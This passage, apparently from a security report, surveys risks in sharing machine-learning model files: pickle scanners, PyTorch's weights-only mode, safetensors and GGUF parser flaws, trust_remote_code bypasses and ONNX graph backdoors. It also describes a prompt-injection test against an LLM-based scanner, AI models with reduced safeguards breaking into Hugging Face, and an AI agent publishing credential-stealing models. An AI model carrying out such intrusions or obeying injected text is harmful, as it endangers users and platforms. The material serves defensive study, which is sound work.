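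| DITTO | How the file uses sensitive functions | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns count only files that the scanner could analyze. PickleScan's zero therefore makes it look better than it is, because seven malicious files that it could not read are left out. DITTO analyzed every file and missed none of the 92.

However, 92 files is a small sample. A scanner that misses up to about 3 percent of similar attacks could still plausibly catch all 92. Future attacks may well differ from these, since attackers can study DITTO once it is public.

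DITTO's results also depend on which language model it uses. The figures above are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DITTO made no mistakes. With GPT-4.1 nano, it had fewer false alarms than with DeepSeek but missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Those 24 were demonstrations that ran a harmless command to prove that code could run, which Qin and colleagues count as malicious. JFrog also found it difficult to decide which of its finds were attacks, so scanners disagree partly about what counts as malicious.

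The researchers read DITTO's 20 false alarms from three runs. In 13, the record didn't contain enough information to show that the file was harmless. In the other seven, the language model's explanation described a harmless file, but its verdict was "likely malicious".

A malicious file could also contain text instructing the language model to ignore the danger. When Qin and colleagues tried this, DITTO still caught the attack, but they describe the test as preliminary and accept that a more sophisticated attempt might work.

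### What the error rates mean for a whole hub

In the study that led to DITTO, PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 benign files, or 25.1 percent. If almost all of the 9,544 pickle files that Qin and colleagues found in popular repositories are harmless, scanning them with PickleScan would produce about 2,400 false alarms at that rate (9,544 × 0.251). DITTO, with a false alarm rate of 0.7 percent, would produce about 67. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need about 200 hours to check PickleScan's alarms and less than six to check DITTO's.

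The difference also affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. If ten of the 9,544 files were malicious and both scanners caught all ten, only about 1 in 240 of PickleScan's alarms would be correct, compared with about 1 in 8 of DITTO's. Even with a very accurate scanner, most alarms are false when malicious files are rare.

DITTO's accuracy requires more computing time. It takes about 4.2 seconds per file, compared with about 0.2 for PickleScan, so scanning the whole collection would take roughly 11 hours instead of half an hour. The extra time seems worthwhile if it saves nearly 200 hours of human work.

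These numbers are rough, because the 706 files were not a random sample. They were the 685 files without a scan result and the 21 that Hugging Face had wrongly marked as unsafe. Among the 685 alone, PickleScan's rate was 22.8 percent, which would still mean almost 2,200 false alarms.

Other studies give very different rates for the same tools. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) introduces another new scanner and also tests PickleScan. PickleScan wrongly flagged about 7 percent of benign files in a collection from Kellas and colleagues, but every benign file in Ohayon and colleagues' own collection. Kellas and colleagues found that ModelScan wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of their benign models, while Ohayon and colleagues found that it flagged all the benign files in nearly the same set. Part of the gap may be because Ohayon and colleagues counted any issue ModelScan reported, regardless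 of severity, as a verdict of "malicious". A scanner's error rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the test files and of what the researchers counted as an alarm.

### Judging a file by its mix of instructions

SafePickle counts how often each type of pickle instruction occurs in a file and divides by the total number of instructions, so a file with 1,000 instructions of which 20 are calls gets a value of 0.02 for calls. A small classifier learns from labeled examples which mixtures of instructions are typical of malicious files. The method takes less than a thousandth of a second per file and uses no lists, language model, or knowledge of the library that produced the model.

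Ohayon and colleagues trained and tested SafePickle on 727 files from Hugging Face, of which 79 were malicious. Their best version caught 87.5 percent of the malicious test files and passed 96.9 percent of the benign ones. They also report an F1 score of 90, against at most 63 for existing scanners. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

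The reported rates are consistent with a test set in which SafePickle caught 14 of 16 malicious files and wrongly flagged 4 of 130 benign ones. The formula then gives 28 / (28 + 4 + 2), or about 82 percent. Reaching 90 percent requires averaging this with the score for recognizing benign files, which is about 98 percent. The existing scanners' scores appear to count malicious files only. SafePickle was still well ahead on these files, but by less than the published comparison suggests.

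SafePickle did worse when the researchers trained it on their own collection and tested it on that of Kellas and colleagues. It caught 93 percent of malicious files but passed only 60.8 percent of benign ones. The researchers report an F1 score of 81.2 for this test, below PickleScan's 86.8. The 81.2 is hard to reconcile with the two rates, which would give a score of about 59. SafePickle did best on nine files that its developers recreated from research on evading scanners. It identified all nine, while the older scanners mostly failed to read them.

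### PyTorch's weights-only mode

A restricted loader refuses anything outside its permitted set, without having to judge whether the file is malicious. It should therefore block attacks nobody has seen before, but it also rejects legitimate models that use anything outside that set.

PyTorch has had a restricted loader, called weights-only mode, since version 1.13 in 2022, but users had to turn it on themselves until version 2.6 made it the default on January 29, 2025 (PyTorch, 2025). mikaylagawarecki explained the change in *BC-Breaking Change*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, and cited the ByteDance intern as a recent example of someone hiding code in saved models.

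Plain dictionaries of weights load as before. Complete models now fail to load unless the user turns the mode off. PyTorch had long advised against saving models this way. For some other objects, such as NumPy arrays, the error message lists the functions users would have to permit, but users can't tell from it whether permitting them is safe.

Kellas and colleagues selected the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle files and were able to examine 1,426 of them. In 219 (15.4 percent), weights-only mode would refuse at least one file. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in the previous month.

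Library developers sometimes switch the mode off for their users. Flair, a library for analyzing text, does this because its models need functions that PyTorch doesn't permit. One flair model that recognizes names in English text has over a million downloads. Its users load it without PyTorch's protection, and Hugging Face's scanner warns them that it contains suspicious imports. Kellas and colleagues found that the model was harmless only by reading its instructions and then flair's source code, which few users will do.

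Weights-only mode has also had serious flaws. CVE-2025-32434 let a malicious file run commands on the user's computer even with the mode switched on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and PyTorch fixed it in 2.6, the version that also changed the default. The entry appeared in April 2025, almost three months after that release, and until then users of older versions who had switched the mode on would have had good reason to feel safe.

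GitHub's advisory describes CVE-2026-24747, a memory corruption flaw in PyTorch. PyTorch did not properly check some of the instructions and size information in a file, and an attacker might be able to use this to run code. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 8.8 and lists version 2.10 as the fixed version. PyTorch released that version on January 21, 2026, six days before the advisory came out.

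A fix helps only people who install it. In mid-2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed the PyTorch packages as vulnerable in two releases of Debian, a widely used version of Linux. One of these packages, PyTorch 1.13.1, also predates the change of default by more than two years.

Weights-only mode is still a much stronger protection than a scanner, because PyTorch could correct both flaws, whereas a list of forbidden names will always have gaps. In Kellas and colleagues' tests, the mode blocked all 84 files in the malicious group but loaded only 157 of 252 benign models (62.3 percent). All 95 refusals involved four libraries: flair, the speech library PyAnnote, and two versions of YOLO. Every model for the other twelve libraries loaded.

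### PickleBall: a separate list for each library

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to handle libraries like these four. It makes a separate list of what to permit for each library, because a single list covering every library's needs would allow too much that attackers could use.

The user names a library and the type of model the file should contain. PickleBall reads the library's source code and looks up that type of model, then the types of its components, and so on until it finds nothing new. It then produces a list of what a file may import and a much shorter list of what it may call. For the newer version of YOLO, a file may import 1,816 functions and classes but call only 61. Making the lists takes about 14 seconds for a typical library, and nobody has to repeat the work until the library changes.

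Some needed items do not appear in the source code, because Python lets a program attach new parts to an object after creating it. When a file imports something that is not on the list, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object that does nothing, and it raises an error only if the program later uses the dummy. Twelve flair models loaded this way. The missing items were records left over from training, which the models didn't need to analyze text.

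PickleBall loaded 201 of the 252 benign models (79.8 percent) with the same results as ordinary loading. Of the 51 that failed, 44 were YOLO models. The researchers attribute these failures to the library's code and the saved file sometimes using different names for the same component. This looks fixable, and a fix would bring the success rate close to 100 percent. For now the method also takes some manual work, since the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before PickleBall could analyze them.

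PickleBall also blocked all 84 models in the malicious group. Qin and colleagues later examined one of them, ran it in isolation and found it harmless, so 83 is a better count of the attacks PickleBall stopped.

An attacker might still find a harmful way to combine functions that PickleBall permits. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but have not ruled one out.

By design, PickleBall also does not address altered weights. They load without an error in PickleBall or in weights-only mode because rebuilding them takes the same functions as rebuilding the original weights.

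## Safetensors and GGUF: storing weights as data

PickleBall and PyTorch's weights-only mode restrict what a pickle file can do while it loads. Safetensors and GGUF instead store the weights without any instructions for rebuilding them. A file in either format contains a description of the arrays followed by the numbers in them. The loading software uses the description to find each array and copy it into memory.

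### The safetensors layout

Docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, the reference documentation for the safetensors library, sets out a layout with three parts:

1. The first eight bytes hold a single whole number, the length of the header in bytes.
2. The header is a piece of text in JSON, a common format for structured data. It gives each array's name, numerical type, shape, and start and end positions.
3. The rest of the file is the raw numbers, one array after another.

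Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* has an example that saves a 2 by 2 array named *embedding*. PyTorch normally uses 32 bits, or four bytes, for each number, so the array takes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 bytes. If it were the only array in the file, the header could look like this:

```
{"embedding":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}
```

"F32" means 32-bit numbers. The two positions are measured from the start of the data, and the second is just past the array's last byte. This header is 65 bytes long, so the whole file is 8 + 65 + 16 = 89 bytes. Software may add spaces to the end of the header, which would make the file slightly longer.

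Before using the arrays, the loader can check that the header matches the data. The first array must start at position 0, and each later one must start where the previous one ended. The last array must end exactly where the file does. For every array, the positions must also agree with the shape and type:

end − start = number of entries × bytes per entry

The *embedding* array passes the check because it runs from position 0 to position 16, and its four entries take 4 bytes each. The documentation's example also has a 2 by 3 array named *attention*, which needs 24 bytes. If it came second, it would have to run from position 16 to position 40. If *embedding* were given a 2 by 3 shape but its positions stayed at 0 and 16, the header would fail the check, because six entries don't fit in 16 bytes.

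The check only covers sizes. If someone replaced the four numbers in *embedding* with four others, the file would still pass, so a valid safetensors file can have a backdoor in its weights.

Known positions also make loading faster, because a program can read only the array it needs. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that loading is around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor. Hugging Face limits the header to 100 megabytes so that a file can't tie up a computer with an enormous one.

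### What safetensors leaves out

Apart from the arrays and their descriptions, a safetensors file can hold only text labels, such as a name for the model's version. It can't hold functions, custom classes or the model's design. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) points out that this greatly limits what developers can save and may put some of them off the format.

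Users must therefore get the model's design from somewhere else. This is easy when a common library already supports the model, but otherwise they may have to run the publisher's own Python files.

Safetensors also stores arrays less flexibly than pickle. A PyTorch file can record that one array is every second entry of another. Safetensors requires each array's numbers to be packed together, so a developer has to copy those entries out before saving them. Many language models use the same array to read tokens and to choose the next one. Two safetensors entries cannot point to the same bytes, so developers usually store the array once and have the model's code use it for both purposes. If the code doesn't do this correctly, the model may load without an error and give poor answers.

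### GGUF beside safetensors

A single GGUF file is meant to contain everything a program needs to load a model, according to *gguf.md*, Debian's copy of the format's specification. GGUF files therefore hold much more than safetensors files do.

| Part of the file | safetensors | GGUF |
|---|---|---|
| Opening bytes | Length of the header | The letters "GGUF", the format version, and the numbers of arrays and settings |
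| Settings | Optional text labels | Numbers, text, true-or-false values and lists, including the tokenizer and chat template |
| Description of each array | Name, type, shape, start and end | Name, type, shape and start |
| Raw numbers | Arrays directly after one another | Arrays with padding between them |

Each GGUF array must start at a multiple of a fixed number of bytes, normally 32. The 16-byte *embedding* array would start at 0 and the next at 32, after 16 bytes of padding.

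GGUF doesn't record where an array ends, so the loader has to calculate this from the shape and type. That is harder for quantized weights. One of GGUF's simplest 4-bit types groups weights into blocks of 32 and stores each block in 18 bytes, two for the scale factor and 16 for the small whole numbers. An array of 1,024 weights therefore has 32 blocks and takes 576 bytes. A GGUF loader must implement such a rule for every type it supports, and must also read settings that may contain lists within lists.

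The chat template is the only part of a GGUF file that is a program. Attackers have begun to use GGUF files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models found in a scan of 3.27 million repositories.

### Flaws in GGUF parsers

A parser is the part of a program that works out a file's structure. Weights in a data-only file cannot call a function, but the parser still relies on numbers in the file, such as an array's size. If it uses a false number without checking it, it may read or overwrite memory unrelated to the model.

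One way this happens is through integer overflow. Computers usually store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits, and a result that is too large wraps around, as a car's odometer goes back to zero after its highest reading. A parser that multiplies several large sizes can therefore get a small number, set aside too little memory, and copy the data past the end of it. In the worst case, an attacker who controls that data can make the program run code of their choosing.

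llama.cpp, a widely used program for running GGUF models, has had this problem twice in the same function. NVD's *CVE-2025-53630 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes an overflow that could make llama.cpp read or write outside the intended memory. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), published that July, gives it a severity of 8.9 out of 10. The developers fixed it, but NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026) reports that they overlooked some areas, which left a similar overflow for them to fix in 2026. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026), from May of that year, lists several more flaws in llama.cpp's GGUF parsers and rates them from medium to critical.

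Ollama, another popular program, lacked the kind of size check that safetensors makes possible. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026), Ollama's quantization code used the number of entries given in the file without comparing it with the amount of data. If the number was too high, Ollama read past the data into other parts of its memory and saved what it found there in the new model. An attacker who could upload files to an Ollama server could retrieve that model and search it for secrets. Jeremy Brown found the flaw with the help of AI. The CERT Coordination Center could not reach Ollama's developers and published its warning on April 22 without a patch.

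In May, The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reported a memory leak in Ollama's GGUF loader that probably affected more than 300,000 servers. Version 0.17.1 fixed it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* warns that the leaked memory could include access keys, an operator's instructions to the model and users' conversations. The two Ollama flaws have different identification numbers, but their descriptions are so similar that the flaws may not be independent mistakes.

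These are accidental holes in Guido van Rossum's sense, unlike pickle's ability to call functions, and developers can close them by checking sizes properly. A data-only format makes safe loading possible, but actual safety depends on the parser and on whether the user has installed its latest fixes.

### The 2023 audit of safetensors

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. Before making it the default, the company joined EleutherAI and Stability AI in seeking an outside review. Two consultants from Trail of Bits examined the library from March 20 to 24, 2023.

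*Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) describes a week's work by two people and lists ten findings. None was rated high in severity, three were medium, three low and three informational, and one was undetermined. EleutherAI announced that the audit had found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, but acknowledged that nobody can prove a program has no flaws.

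Some mistakes in the safetensors library resembled those in the GGUF parsers. The library multiplied sizes without guarding against overflow and did not check whether the arrays in the header fitted inside the file. But the consequences were milder because the library is written in Rust, a programming language that normally stops a program when it tries to read beyond the end of an array. A bad file could crash the program but should not expose its memory. llama.cpp is written mainly in C++, which does not always make this check. Ollama's language, Go, usually does, but the faulty code used a feature that bypasses it. Dahlgren and colleagues rated the safetensors library strong on memory safety and weak on arithmetic, data handling and documentation.

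### One file that two programs read as different models

One medium-severity finding was that the library accepted extra data after the last array. Someone could append a complete file in another format, and if that format allows unrelated data to come first, the combined file would be valid in both formats. Dahlgren and colleagues made working examples that combined safetensors with a Keras model, a PDF, a ZIP archive and a TensorFlow data file.

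Suppose a shop's security team tests a combined file with software that reads it as safetensors, and finds a model that answers customers correctly. The shop's website might read the same file as a Keras model and load the other model inside it, which could give different answers or run code. Comparing the two copies would not reveal the problem, because they are identical. Hugging Face fixed this by making the safetensors library reject files with anything after the last array.

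Two programs could also read the same safetensors file differently even if it contains no extra data. The file's header is JSON, and the general JSON standards do not settle what a program should do if the same name appears twice. Hugging Face's library rejects such a header, but Python's built-in JSON reader keeps the second entry, and a popular reader for Go keeps the first. Programs built on these readers could load different weights under the same name. Dahlgren and colleagues found existing independent safetensors readers that accepted repeated names without a warning.

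Hugging Face responded by stating in the Safetensors documentation that repeated names are forbidden. It could not correct other people's software, and it added in the documentation, "Not all parsers may respect this." An organization that tests a model with one program and runs it with another still has reason to check that both reject invalid files.

When Trail of Bits reviewed the fixes in April 2023, it counted nine of the ten findings as resolved. For six of them, Hugging Face had changed the code, the tests or the list of other software the library needs. The other three fixes were less complete. Hugging Face documented the rule on repeated names, documented that arrays may contain infinity or invalid numbers, and added a warning to a script that converted PyTorch files. The unresolved finding concerned empty arrays, which Hugging Face banned at first but had to allow again because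 PyTorch and other libraries produce them.

Trail of Bits also suggested replacing JSON with a stricter format and adding an identifying mark and a version number. GGUF has both the mark and the version number. Three years later, Hugging Face still described a safetensors file as a JSON header followed by raw data.

### From a new format to the usual choice

Early adoption of safetensors depended heavily on automatic conversion. Anyone could ask Hugging Face's online conversion service to convert any public model. The service read the repository's PyTorch file, made a safetensors copy and proposed adding it through a pull request, a suggested change that the repository's owner can accept, reject or ignore.

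Casey and colleagues studied 1,032 repositories that existed before safetensors and that their owners had changed in 2024. Someone who also worked on the safetensors project added the first safetensors files six days after the format's release. Accepted proposals from the conversion service made up 95.7 percent of the changes that added safetensors files to these repositories. Of the converted repositories, 98.7 percent also kept their old PyTorch file.

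The audit gave the format's backers more confidence. When EleutherAI announced the results, it said that Hugging Face would install safetensors automatically with transformers, its main software library, and later save models in the format by default. Transformers already loaded a safetensors file instead of a pickle file if both were available and the user had safetensors installed.

On April 8, 2026, safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Hugging Face transferred the trademark, the code repository and control over the project's rules, but the two main maintainers still run it day to day. They are also working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch itself may use safetensors to save models. In The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), Matt White, the foundation's technology chief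 for AI, calls the format "a de facto standard" for distributing open-weight models.

### How much pickle remains

Pickle seems to have become much less common. Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9 percent of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025, and Qin and colleagues found it in 9.3 percent of the popular repositories they studied in 2026.

However, the two percentages are not directly comparable. The first study included repositories of any age, many of them created before safetensors existed. The second included only those created between July 2025 and June 2026, and no repository could be in both.

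Kellas and colleagues' sample had 16,661 repositories, about 7,480 of which contained pickle. Qin and colleagues' sample had 10,023, of which 929 (9.3 percent) contained it. As a rough estimate, if every repository in the first sample had remained popular and kept its files, about 8,410 of the 26,684 repositories in the combined samples, or 32 percent, would contain pickle. The true share in mid-2026 could be higher or lower, since some older models will have lost users and others will have gained them. But it is unlikely to have fallen to 9.3 percent while people continued to use so many older models.

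The studies also identified pickle files differently. Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions, which can be misleading. Qin and colleagues started with extensions too, but then used Hugging Face's scan results or examined the file. They removed 580 of 10,125 suspected files (less than 6 percent) because loading them didn't require pickle, so mistaken extensions probably explain only a small part of the gap.

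New publishers appear to be choosing data-only formats much more often, but old pickle files will be around for years. In March 2025, 21 percent of the popular repositories offered models only in pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. Kellas and colleagues also found that downloads of repositories with pickle files were still rising.

Those download figures overstate the danger somewhat. Repositories with any pickle file had about 2.1 billion monthly downloads, but 1.7 billion of these were for repositories that also had a safetensors version. Many users of those repositories would have loaded the safetensors file instead of the pickle one. The other 400 million or so downloads were for repositories with no safetensors version.

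### What developers think of safetensors

Most repository owners did nothing when the conversion service offered them a safetensors file. Of the 43,596 proposals that Casey and colleagues collected from the service, owners had accepted 13.9 percent and left 83.5 percent open. Acceptance rose from 12.7 percent in 2023 to 30.6 percent in 2024. Owners accepted 93 percent of the proposals from Hugging Face staff.

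An unanswered proposal is weak evidence of what a model's owner thinks of safetensors. Many owners had not asked for a conversion and may never have noticed the proposal, and others may have stopped maintaining their models. The researchers suggest that outside developers either do not trust the conversion service or do not want to use it, which may be true of some.

The researchers read 418 developer discussions from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face. Many people wanted practical help with loading or converting files. Some worried about the security of pickle, but one developer wrote that the point of safetensors was faster loading more than "precaution". Another asked why the format was needed at all, and Hugging Face's staff explained what an attacker could do with a pickle file. The format's speed may have helped it spread among people who would not have switched for security alone.

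Some developers held back because they feared conversion would damage a working model. In discussions of the service's proposals, they reported files that would not load, models that performed worse and, in one case, a converted model that behaved like the original version rather than the refined one. Hugging Face's developers said the service compared a model's results before and after conversion, but not all of its internal calculations.

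Casey and colleagues consider these complaints a possible sign that safetensors alters weights, but they did not compare the stored numbers, so the complaints alone do not establish this. Conversion mistakes are a more likely cause, because the format is designed to preserve every number exactly. A converter might choose the wrong file, leave out an array, or fail to reconnect an array that the model uses in two places. These errors can change a model's behavior just as deliberate tampering can, so it is sensible for developers to test a converted file before accepting it.

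### The conversion service that could be hijacked

Converting a pickle-based model to safetensors can be dangerous even if the resulting file is harmless to load. The conversion program must first extract the arrays from the pickle file, usually by loading it. If the file is malicious, loading it runs its code on the machine doing the conversion.

Trail of Bits had raised this problem in its 2023 audit. Hugging Face's conversion script loaded PyTorch files without restrictions, and the auditors could not rate the severity because they did not know whether the company ran the script on the hub. They recommended using weights-only mode if possible or removing the script. Hugging Face added a warning for people who ran the script themselves, and Trail of Bits marked the finding resolved.

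HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, published in February 2024, shows that Hugging Face's online conversion service was loading files in the same unsafe way. HiddenLayer submitted a specially made model to the live service and got its own code to run there and contact an outside server. The code ran in an isolated environment, so Hugging Face's main systems were not at much risk. But the service could propose changes to other people's repositories as Hugging Face's official conversion account.

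HiddenLayer concluded that an attacker could steal the account's credentials and propose altered models to any repository on the site, though it did not take the credentials itself. It also built an imitation of the service and showed that an attacker's changes could stay in place for the next user. On the real service, this could have let an attacker alter each model that people submitted or steal the access keys of users converting private models. HiddenLayer did neither to real users.

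The conversion account had made 42,657 contributions by then. HiddenLayer wrote that owners widely accepted its changes without dispute, which conflicts with the 13.9 percent acceptance rate that Casey and colleagues found. Even at that rate, owners would have accepted about 6,000 changes. Google and Microsoft had both accepted changes from the account, and one of the Google models had 3.8 million downloads in a month. HiddenLayer found no sign that anyone had tampered with it.

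HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the problem before publishing, so that the company could close or protect the service. Casey and colleagues noticed a burst of 131 conversions on March 27, 2024, about five weeks after publication. They guessed, without concrete evidence, that Hugging Face had just released a safer version.

A safer service could load each file with a restricted loader, in an environment that has no credentials, and pass only the arrays to a separate program that proposes the change. A repository owner who still has a trusted original can also check the conversion by loading the original in weights-only mode and comparing it with the new file, array by array. Quantization changes the weights, but an ordinary conversion to safetensors should not, so every number should match unless the converter deliberately changed the numerical type.

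## Code and computation graphs shipped beside the weights

A safetensors file stores a model's weights but not its architecture. If Hugging Face's transformers library does not already support that architecture, the publisher's own Python files have to define it, so a repository can run code on a user's computer even if its weights file contains none.

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, explain that early neural networks were built from standard layers that a list of settings could describe. Many newer models have parts that such a list can't describe, such as a new method for tracking word order. Without the publisher's code, every user would have to rewrite those parts.

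Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74 percent. These include prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1, and their share has grown. Publishers created fewer than 100 such repositories a month in late 2022 and 4,898 in April 2025. The researchers identified them by tags and file names, so the total may include some whose code a library never runs.

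### What a user agrees to by trusting remote code

When a program loads a model with the transformers library, the library first reads the repository's configuration file, which can name Python files that define the model. The library runs those files to build the model, then loads the stored weights into it. Harmful code in the Python files would therefore run before the library read any weights.

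A Hugging Face setting called trust_remote_code controls whether loading a model can run custom code shipped with it. The setting is off by default, and loading a model that needs custom code should then stop with an error. Hugging Face's *Loading models* advises users to take extra care with custom models, even though the company scans every repository for malware.

A user who turns the setting on allows the publisher's files to do anything that the user's own programs can do, such as reading passwords or sending data over the network. The permission also covers code the user has never seen, because the publisher, or anyone who steals the publisher's account, can change the files later. Hugging Face therefore recommends pinning a revision, which means specifying the identifier of one saved version of the repository so that the program keeps loading the same files. Pinning gives no protection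 if that version was already malicious.

Suppose the shop from earlier examples finds that the weights in a repository exactly match the developer's originals. The custom Python code shipped with them could still steal the shop's passwords, use the weights in a different calculation, or rewrite the model's answers about refunds before customers see them. The first is a host compromise and the other two are behavioral tampering, and comparing the weights would not reveal any of them.

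Tools designed for model files are little help here. Siddiq and colleagues ran PickleScan, ModelScan and two other scanners on the repositories they had collected, and none reported anything in the code that runs during loading. Bandit, which looks for risky patterns in Python programs, flagged 7.7 percent of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78 percent of its findings were assert statements, which programmers routinely use to check their assumptions. Neither result is much use for estimating how many repositories are malicious.

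Semgrep, another general code checker, most often reported unsafe loading of saved objects, much of it involving pickle. A repository can therefore provide its weights in safetensors and still contain Python code that loads a pickle file.

### Library flaws that bypassed the setting

In 2026, security researchers disclosed several flaws in Hugging Face's libraries that let a repository run code on the computers of users who had left trust_remote_code off. The table lists one in transformers that became widely known in June and three that researchers described in July, all in diffusers, a library for generating images, video and audio.

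| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in | Why the setting failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, with the optional kernels package | 5.3.0 | The configuration could make the library fetch and run code without checking for consent |
| CVE-2026-44827 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | The consent check and the loader used different rules to recognize custom code |
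| CVE-2026-45804 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | The repository could change between the check and the main download |
| CVE-2026-44513 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | The check could examine the wrong repository or not run at all |

Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* traces the transformers flaw to a feature that downloads faster versions of some of a model's calculations. These versions are Python packages on the Hugging Face hub. A malicious configuration file could point the library to a package the attacker chose, and the library would run it. The model could then load and work normally, giving the user no reason for suspicion.

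Hugging Face released the fix on March 4, nine days after Pluto Security reported the flaw. The library now ignores the dangerous settings when they come from a downloaded configuration, and it requires consent for packages outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted settings. The fix instead uses a list of forbidden ones, which has the same weakness as a scanner's list of forbidden function names.

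The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability only in one line among routine repairs, and the public database entry did not appear until 81 days after the fix. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reported the flaw on June 4. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23 percent of weekly downloads.

The number of people at risk is harder to estimate. Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions before the fix, but the attack also needed the kernels package, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, less than 1 percent as many. One person or automated system can download a package many times, so neither figure is a number of users. Pluto Security demonstrated the attack but did not report any victims.

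INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version of transformers before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security's narrower range is probably right, because the company identified the code change that introduced the flaw in version 4.56.0. Upgrading to 5.3.0 or later fixes the flaw in either case.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes another way around the setting in transformers 5.2.0. It affected LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. Even if the user had refused custom code, an attacker could use the repository's own configuration to override the refusal for parts of the model.

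The diffusers flaws all arose because the library checked for custom code at one stage and loaded it at a later one, as Zaban and Shani (2026) explain in *FaceHugger*. Any code that the check missed but the loader found could run without the user's consent. To exploit CVE-2026-45804, an attacker had to change the repository in the gap of about 0.3 seconds between two downloads. This would be impractical against one chosen victim but might catch a few of the many people downloading a popular model. Pinning a revision would have protected a user from that flaw, because both downloads would have used the same version.

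Version 0.38.0 moved the check to the point where diffusers loads custom code, so every route passes through it. Zaban and Shani date the release to April 30, while Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, gives May 1. Either way, a fix was available almost three months before most users heard about the flaws.

Zaban and Shani also found a related problem in transformers, which Hugging Face has acknowledged. After a user had agreed to run a repository's code, the library could download a newer version than the one it started with. It printed a warning but ran the new code, so a user who had read the original files could end up running different ones.

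None of these attacks required changing the weights. Someone who followed the usual advice by verifying the weights and leaving trust_remote_code off could still have had their passwords stolen. Pluto Security recommends assuming that loading any model may run code, whatever the settings. Loading models in a sandbox with no access keys and no way to send data out would limit theft, but not changes to the model's answers.

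### An AI agent that published malicious models

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face using a malicious dataset that made code run on one of the company's machines. Zaban and Shani report that OpenAI later attributed the break-in to its own models, whose safeguards it had deliberately reduced for an evaluation. In November, a different AI agent targeted people who download models.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes an investigation by JFrog. On November 24, a new account published what appeared to be a tuned copy of Llama 3.2 1B. The files contained a credential-stealing program instead of a working model. The configuration pointed to Python files that would run if a user turned on trust_remote_code.

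The repository also had the same code in two pickle files and an attempted attack in its chat template. PyTorch's weights-only mode blocks the pickle files, and the transformers library blocks the template attack by restricting what templates can do. Some other programs that run models don't restrict templates this way.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine where it had been created, apparently as a test. It published that machine's secrets on Hugging Face, including an access key, a database password and a list of the agent's tasks. JFrog concluded from these with high confidence that the culprit was an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and built with ARTEX, a framework for AI-driven security testing. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

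The account then uploaded nine malformed repositories to test how software would load them. Five hours after publishing the first model, it published another under a new account name. This model had no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning about it. The code searched for stored models and for the settings of particular databases, so the target may have been a specific service that runs models for customers.

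Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. The two for collecting stolen data were empty, and JFrog found no real victims.

The repository without weights is an extreme case of a danger that checking weights cannot detect. A company whose only rule was to ban pickle files would have accepted it. Leaving trust_remote_code off would have stopped its Python code from running, if the library enforced the setting correctly. ThreatRoundup also suggests letting the servers that load models download from Hugging Face but not upload to it, which would have stopped this program from sending out what it stole.

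Other people could easily repeat the attack. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that ARTEX's developer withdrew the code from public view on October 8, but copies kept spreading. Researchers counted 8,427 publicly reachable ARTEX control pages between June and late November, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the withdrawal. Many of these pages belong to security researchers and authorized testers, and the count includes some pages twice because they moved between servers.

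### How a graph can change a model's output

ONNX files store a model's operations as a computation graph instead of Python code. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT ONNX 200* explains that the operations come from a predefined list, so a model can move between software frameworks without its original code.

A tiny model might have two weights, 0.5 and −1. Its graph multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. For the inputs 4 and 1, the output is 0.5 × 4 + (−1) × 1 = 1. If someone replaced the last operation with one that reverses the sign, the same inputs would give −1, even though the weights were unchanged.

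To make a backdoor, an attacker adds operations that change the graph's output only when the input contains a trigger. The altered graph gives a result that the attacker chose for inputs with the trigger, and the same output as the approved model for all other inputs.

### ShadowLogic

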